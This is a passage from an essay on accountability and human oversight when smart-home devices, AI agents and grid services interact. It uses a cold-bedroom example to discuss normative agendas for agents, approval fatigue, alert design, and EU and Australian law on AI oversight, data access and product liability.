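The thermostat and the tariff service can each pass the test. The thermostat's energy-saving rule tracks the resident's wish for a lower bill, since a resident who didn't care could switch the feature off. The tariff service's block tracks the grid operator's need to reduce the evening load, and would move if the peak moved. An engineer at one company and a manager at the other understand these systems well enough to answer for them.

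Together, the parts fail in two ways. The heating would have stopped at 17:00 whether the resident was asleep upstairs or away at work, so the house didn't track the resident's wish to wake up in a warm room. Nobody at either company understood what the combination would do in this house, so the outcome can't be traced to anyone. Certifying the parts separately would miss both failures.

A coordinating agent that was told about the nap and could read the timetable would track the resident's reasons better. But tracing might get harder, because someone would have to understand both the block and the agent, and the resident who gives the agent instructions probably doesn't. An agent also can't remove the conflict between the resident's wish for heat and the operator's need to reduce the load.

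A rule can still set how far each side has to give way. Germany's newer terms for heat pumps come closer to meeting both conditions than anything inside the house. They allow reduced power but not a complete switch-off, which reflects both parties' reasons, and they require operators to publish their interventions, which identifies who acted. They are still a crude form of tracking because they don't respond to whether anyone is in bed.

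### Setting terms before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while a review of general patterns may come after the harm. They therefore want the principal, meaning the person on whose behalf the agent acts, to set its terms in advance in what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for a household might look like this:

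- **Purposes:** keep the house comfortable at a reasonable cost.
- **Boundaries:** warm rooms early if useful, but never start anything that could unlock a door.
- **Considerations:** a sleeping person's comfort matters more than a small saving.
- **Escalation triggers:** contact someone if a room keeps cooling while the thermostat calls for heat.

The principal later reads what the agent did, compares it with the agenda and revises the agenda. In the paper's main example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision. The research leader would not have seen this pattern by approving refusals one at a time. A heating agent could make the same kind of mistake by saving energy in the room of whoever complains least. Its settings would look reasonable on any given evening,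 but the same person would have the coldest room all winter.

Baum and colleagues hold the principal to "strict moral answerability" when harm occurs. The principal owes those affected an explanation even if the agenda was sound and nobody could have foreseen the harm, because the principal had an earlier chance to take precautions. The principal may not deserve blame, however, if they can justify what happened or give a good excuse. In their view, if the agent didn't follow a sound agenda, its provider must also answer for the harm, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

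Baum and colleagues' account covers a single principal. They say that the control arrangements could include several principals, but that the analysis of responsibility is hard to extend. The argument works because the agenda expresses the commitments of one person's role, such as a supervisor's duty to students, and that person answers for how well it does so. In the cold house, the resident, the thermostat's maker and the grid operator have different roles. Each could write a good agenda, and the harm would come from how two of those agendas interact. Baum and colleagues leave such cases to future work, which would have to develop shared agendas and several layers of inspection.

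This is a serious gap for device networks, but part of the account still applies to them. If two parties can each be fully answerable for one harm, the thermostat's maker can't dismiss a complaint by blaming the tariff service.

### Where one organisation's reach ends

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, begin with the case that Baum and colleagues set aside. Their framework, which the Australian government funded, sorts systems of AI agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may have agreed on shared rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment where no one is in charge. With each step, more of the necessary controls are beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent.

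The framework deals with agents built on language models, so it fits a thermostat only loosely. Still, it shows why the cold house is hard to govern. One organisation controls a thermostat and a sensor from the same maker. But no agreement covers how the thermostat and the tariff service work together, though both affect the same heat pump.

Reid and colleagues warn that a system can change category without its owner noticing. A company may build a service for human customers and govern it alone, until a customer starts sending an agent instead. If residents' agents began requesting overrides through a tariff company's website, the company would have other people's software in a system it had designed for human users.

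They also identify the risk of a "task verification gap", where each agent's behaviour is checked but the combined result isn't checked against what the user wanted. A single organisation can close the gap by ordering a test of the whole system, but separate companies would have to agree on who runs the test and who sees the data. Reid and colleagues also say that an identifiable party should answer for each agent. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough here. A resident with a complete list of responsible parties would have contacted the thermostat's maker and the tariff service, and both could have reported that everything was working normally.

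### Approvals and escalation when attention is short

All these proposals need people to pay attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. The user must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking results and anticipating harm. After enough requests, "approval fatigue" sets in and people stop reading what they approve. They also get less practice at the task itself. The paper links this to Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, the idea that operators of a highly automated system are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

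In 2006, Rogers raised a similar worry about homes but gave no measurements. Mitchell and colleagues cite some, but much of their evidence concerns people who write, program or do other skilled work with AI, and they describe parts of it as early. Turning a heating dial takes less skill than such work. A household could instead lose its knowledge of how the system is set up and what normal operation looks like.

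Their remedies also suit workplaces better than homes. Employers can train overseers to recognise fatigue and rotate them, but a family can't bring in someone new every two hours. More of the work therefore falls to developers. Mitchell and colleagues ask them to add deliberate pauses at important moments and to help users regain their understanding of the situation.

This is also a problem for the normative agenda, because reviewing what an agent did takes attention. Baum and colleagues concede that a principal without support will fail in practice. The households that Jakobi and colleagues studied came to manage by exception, checking only when something seemed wrong, so a weekly review is unlikely to last.

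It makes sense to save approvals for decisions that are rare and either hard to undo or long-lasting, such as signing a tariff contract or installing a rule that will run for months. For everything else, the household has to rely on limits and alerts, and alerts are easy to get wrong. Suppose a monitor checks every 15 minutes whether the bedroom's temperature is as expected, and 1 percent of checks produce a false alarm. The household would get about 29 false alarms a month. If the heating really fails once a month, only one alarm in 30 would be real.

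Waiting for two failed checks in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one every three and a half months if the errors were independent, but a sensor next to a draughty window would fail both checks for the same reason. Waiting would also delay the alert for the cold bedroom from 17:45 to 18:00, when the room would be at 18 °C.

An alert also has to reach somebody who can act on it. An alert to the resident explains the cold and might prompt them to fetch a blanket. The tariff service could restore the heat if it received the alert and had a procedure for such requests. Since the resident may be asleep and the service's office closed, somebody has to decide beforehand what happens when nobody replies. Keeping the heat pump running at reduced power is a better default than leaving it off until somebody gives permission.

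### Which home systems European law covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. Providers must design systems to allow this, and organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

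Few home systems will qualify by the product route. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. Under the July amendment, AI meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or optimisation no longer counts as having a safety function. However, the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

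The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, apply both tests to heating. AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance may be a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that only adjusts heating schedules to a household's habits is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. The thermostat in the cold bedroom seems to belong in the second group. It can't detect who is in the room, though, and 16 °C may be more than uncomfortable for a newborn or a frail person.

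Annex III also classes AI as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in managing the supply of heating or electricity, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. An AI system that protects the grid from overload might qualify, but its overseers would be watching the grid rather than the bedroom. A fixed timetable for blocks probably isn't AI under the Act, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

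The Act exempts people who use AI for personal purposes, so a resident wouldn't have to supervise even a high-risk system. That is reasonable, but it leaves nobody in a private home with the duty to supervise. A care company using the same system in a client's home would have to assign someone.

### Data and compensation

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, helps more with investigating. Since 12 September 2025, users of connected products have been able to obtain the data their products generate, free of charge, and have it sent to another company. Products that go on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make this data accessible. The resident could ask for the hallway sensor's readings and the heat pump's running times, and let an agent combine them.

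The right covers raw and lightly processed data, but not information that a company derives from them with complex methods. For example, "No movement since 15:00" should be available, but a learned estimate that the house is empty might not be. The right also excludes the operator's reasons for a block, since these aren't data from the resident's product. A "user" is someone who owns or rents the product or receives its service, which leaves out most guests. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including stronger protection for trade secrets.

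Compensation falls under Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, though a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new rules. As Jenkins and colleagues note, the new directive makes clear that software can count as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

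Several provisions suit device networks. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an uncomfortable evening. If the cold burst a pipe, the resident might argue that a thermostat sold in Germany should allow for blocked heat pumps. The tariff service would be harder to hold liable, because the directive covers a digital service mainly when it is part of a product and the product's manufacturer supplies or authorises it. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, so if a volunteer's add-on caused the damage,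 the resident might have nobody to sue.

Australia covers part of this without a general AI law. Its consumer law has counted computer software as goods since 2011. Manufacturers are liable for injuries from goods that are less safe than people are entitled to expect, and companies liable for the same loss are jointly liable. But the law doesn't specifically require courts to consider connected products. Since March 2026, security standards for smart devices have covered matters such as default passwords and how long a maker will provide updates. In December 2025 the government chose to build on existing laws instead of passing an AI act, so Australia has no close equivalent of Article 14. This makes little difference in the case of the cold bedroom, because neither legal system requires anyone to check that the room is warm.

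### One party answerable, or duties divided by control

The simplest remedy for the resident would be one company that answers for the whole house. The resident would make one call, and the company would have a strong reason to find harmful combinations before its customers did. This could work where one party chooses the equipment, such as a landlord who installs the heat pump, thermostat and ventilation, or a company that sells them as a package with a tariff.

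Making one company answer for every device works badly in a house where the owner has added devices over ten years. A thermostat maker with that responsibility would want the power to refuse most of the other devices. It might stop supporting other companies' products, and residents would then lose the freedom to combine brands, which standards like Matter were meant to give them. Small developers might leave the market.

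Dividing duties by control avoids this. The thermostat's maker answers for how the thermostat decides that a house is empty, and the grid operator answers for when it interrupts the heating. But everyone can do their duty and the bedroom can still get cold. Companies can manage divided duties internally because someone has authority over everyone involved. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the providers of the most capable AI models should separate risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider's management has to ensure that each gets enough money, staff and information, but a thermostat maker and a grid operator have no common management to do this.

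On balance, each company's duties should match what it controls, with additional duties where two companies' systems meet. A service that can refuse a device's command should have to report any refusal, the reason for it and when it will end. In the cold house, the thermostat would then have shown "blocked until 19:00" at 17:30. The company that provides the thermostat, AI agent or other product the resident deals with should also have to accept the first complaint and pass it to whoever can act. It could do this without controlling anyone else's product. When people get hurt, joint liability already means they don't have to work out each company's share.

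Companies will object that they can't foresee every combination. They couldn't have foreseen the vacuum cleaner that unlocks a door, and making one of them pay for such surprises would mostly raise prices. But a thermostat maker could foresee the heating block, because grid operators publish their timetables and the company could find out about them in an afternoon.
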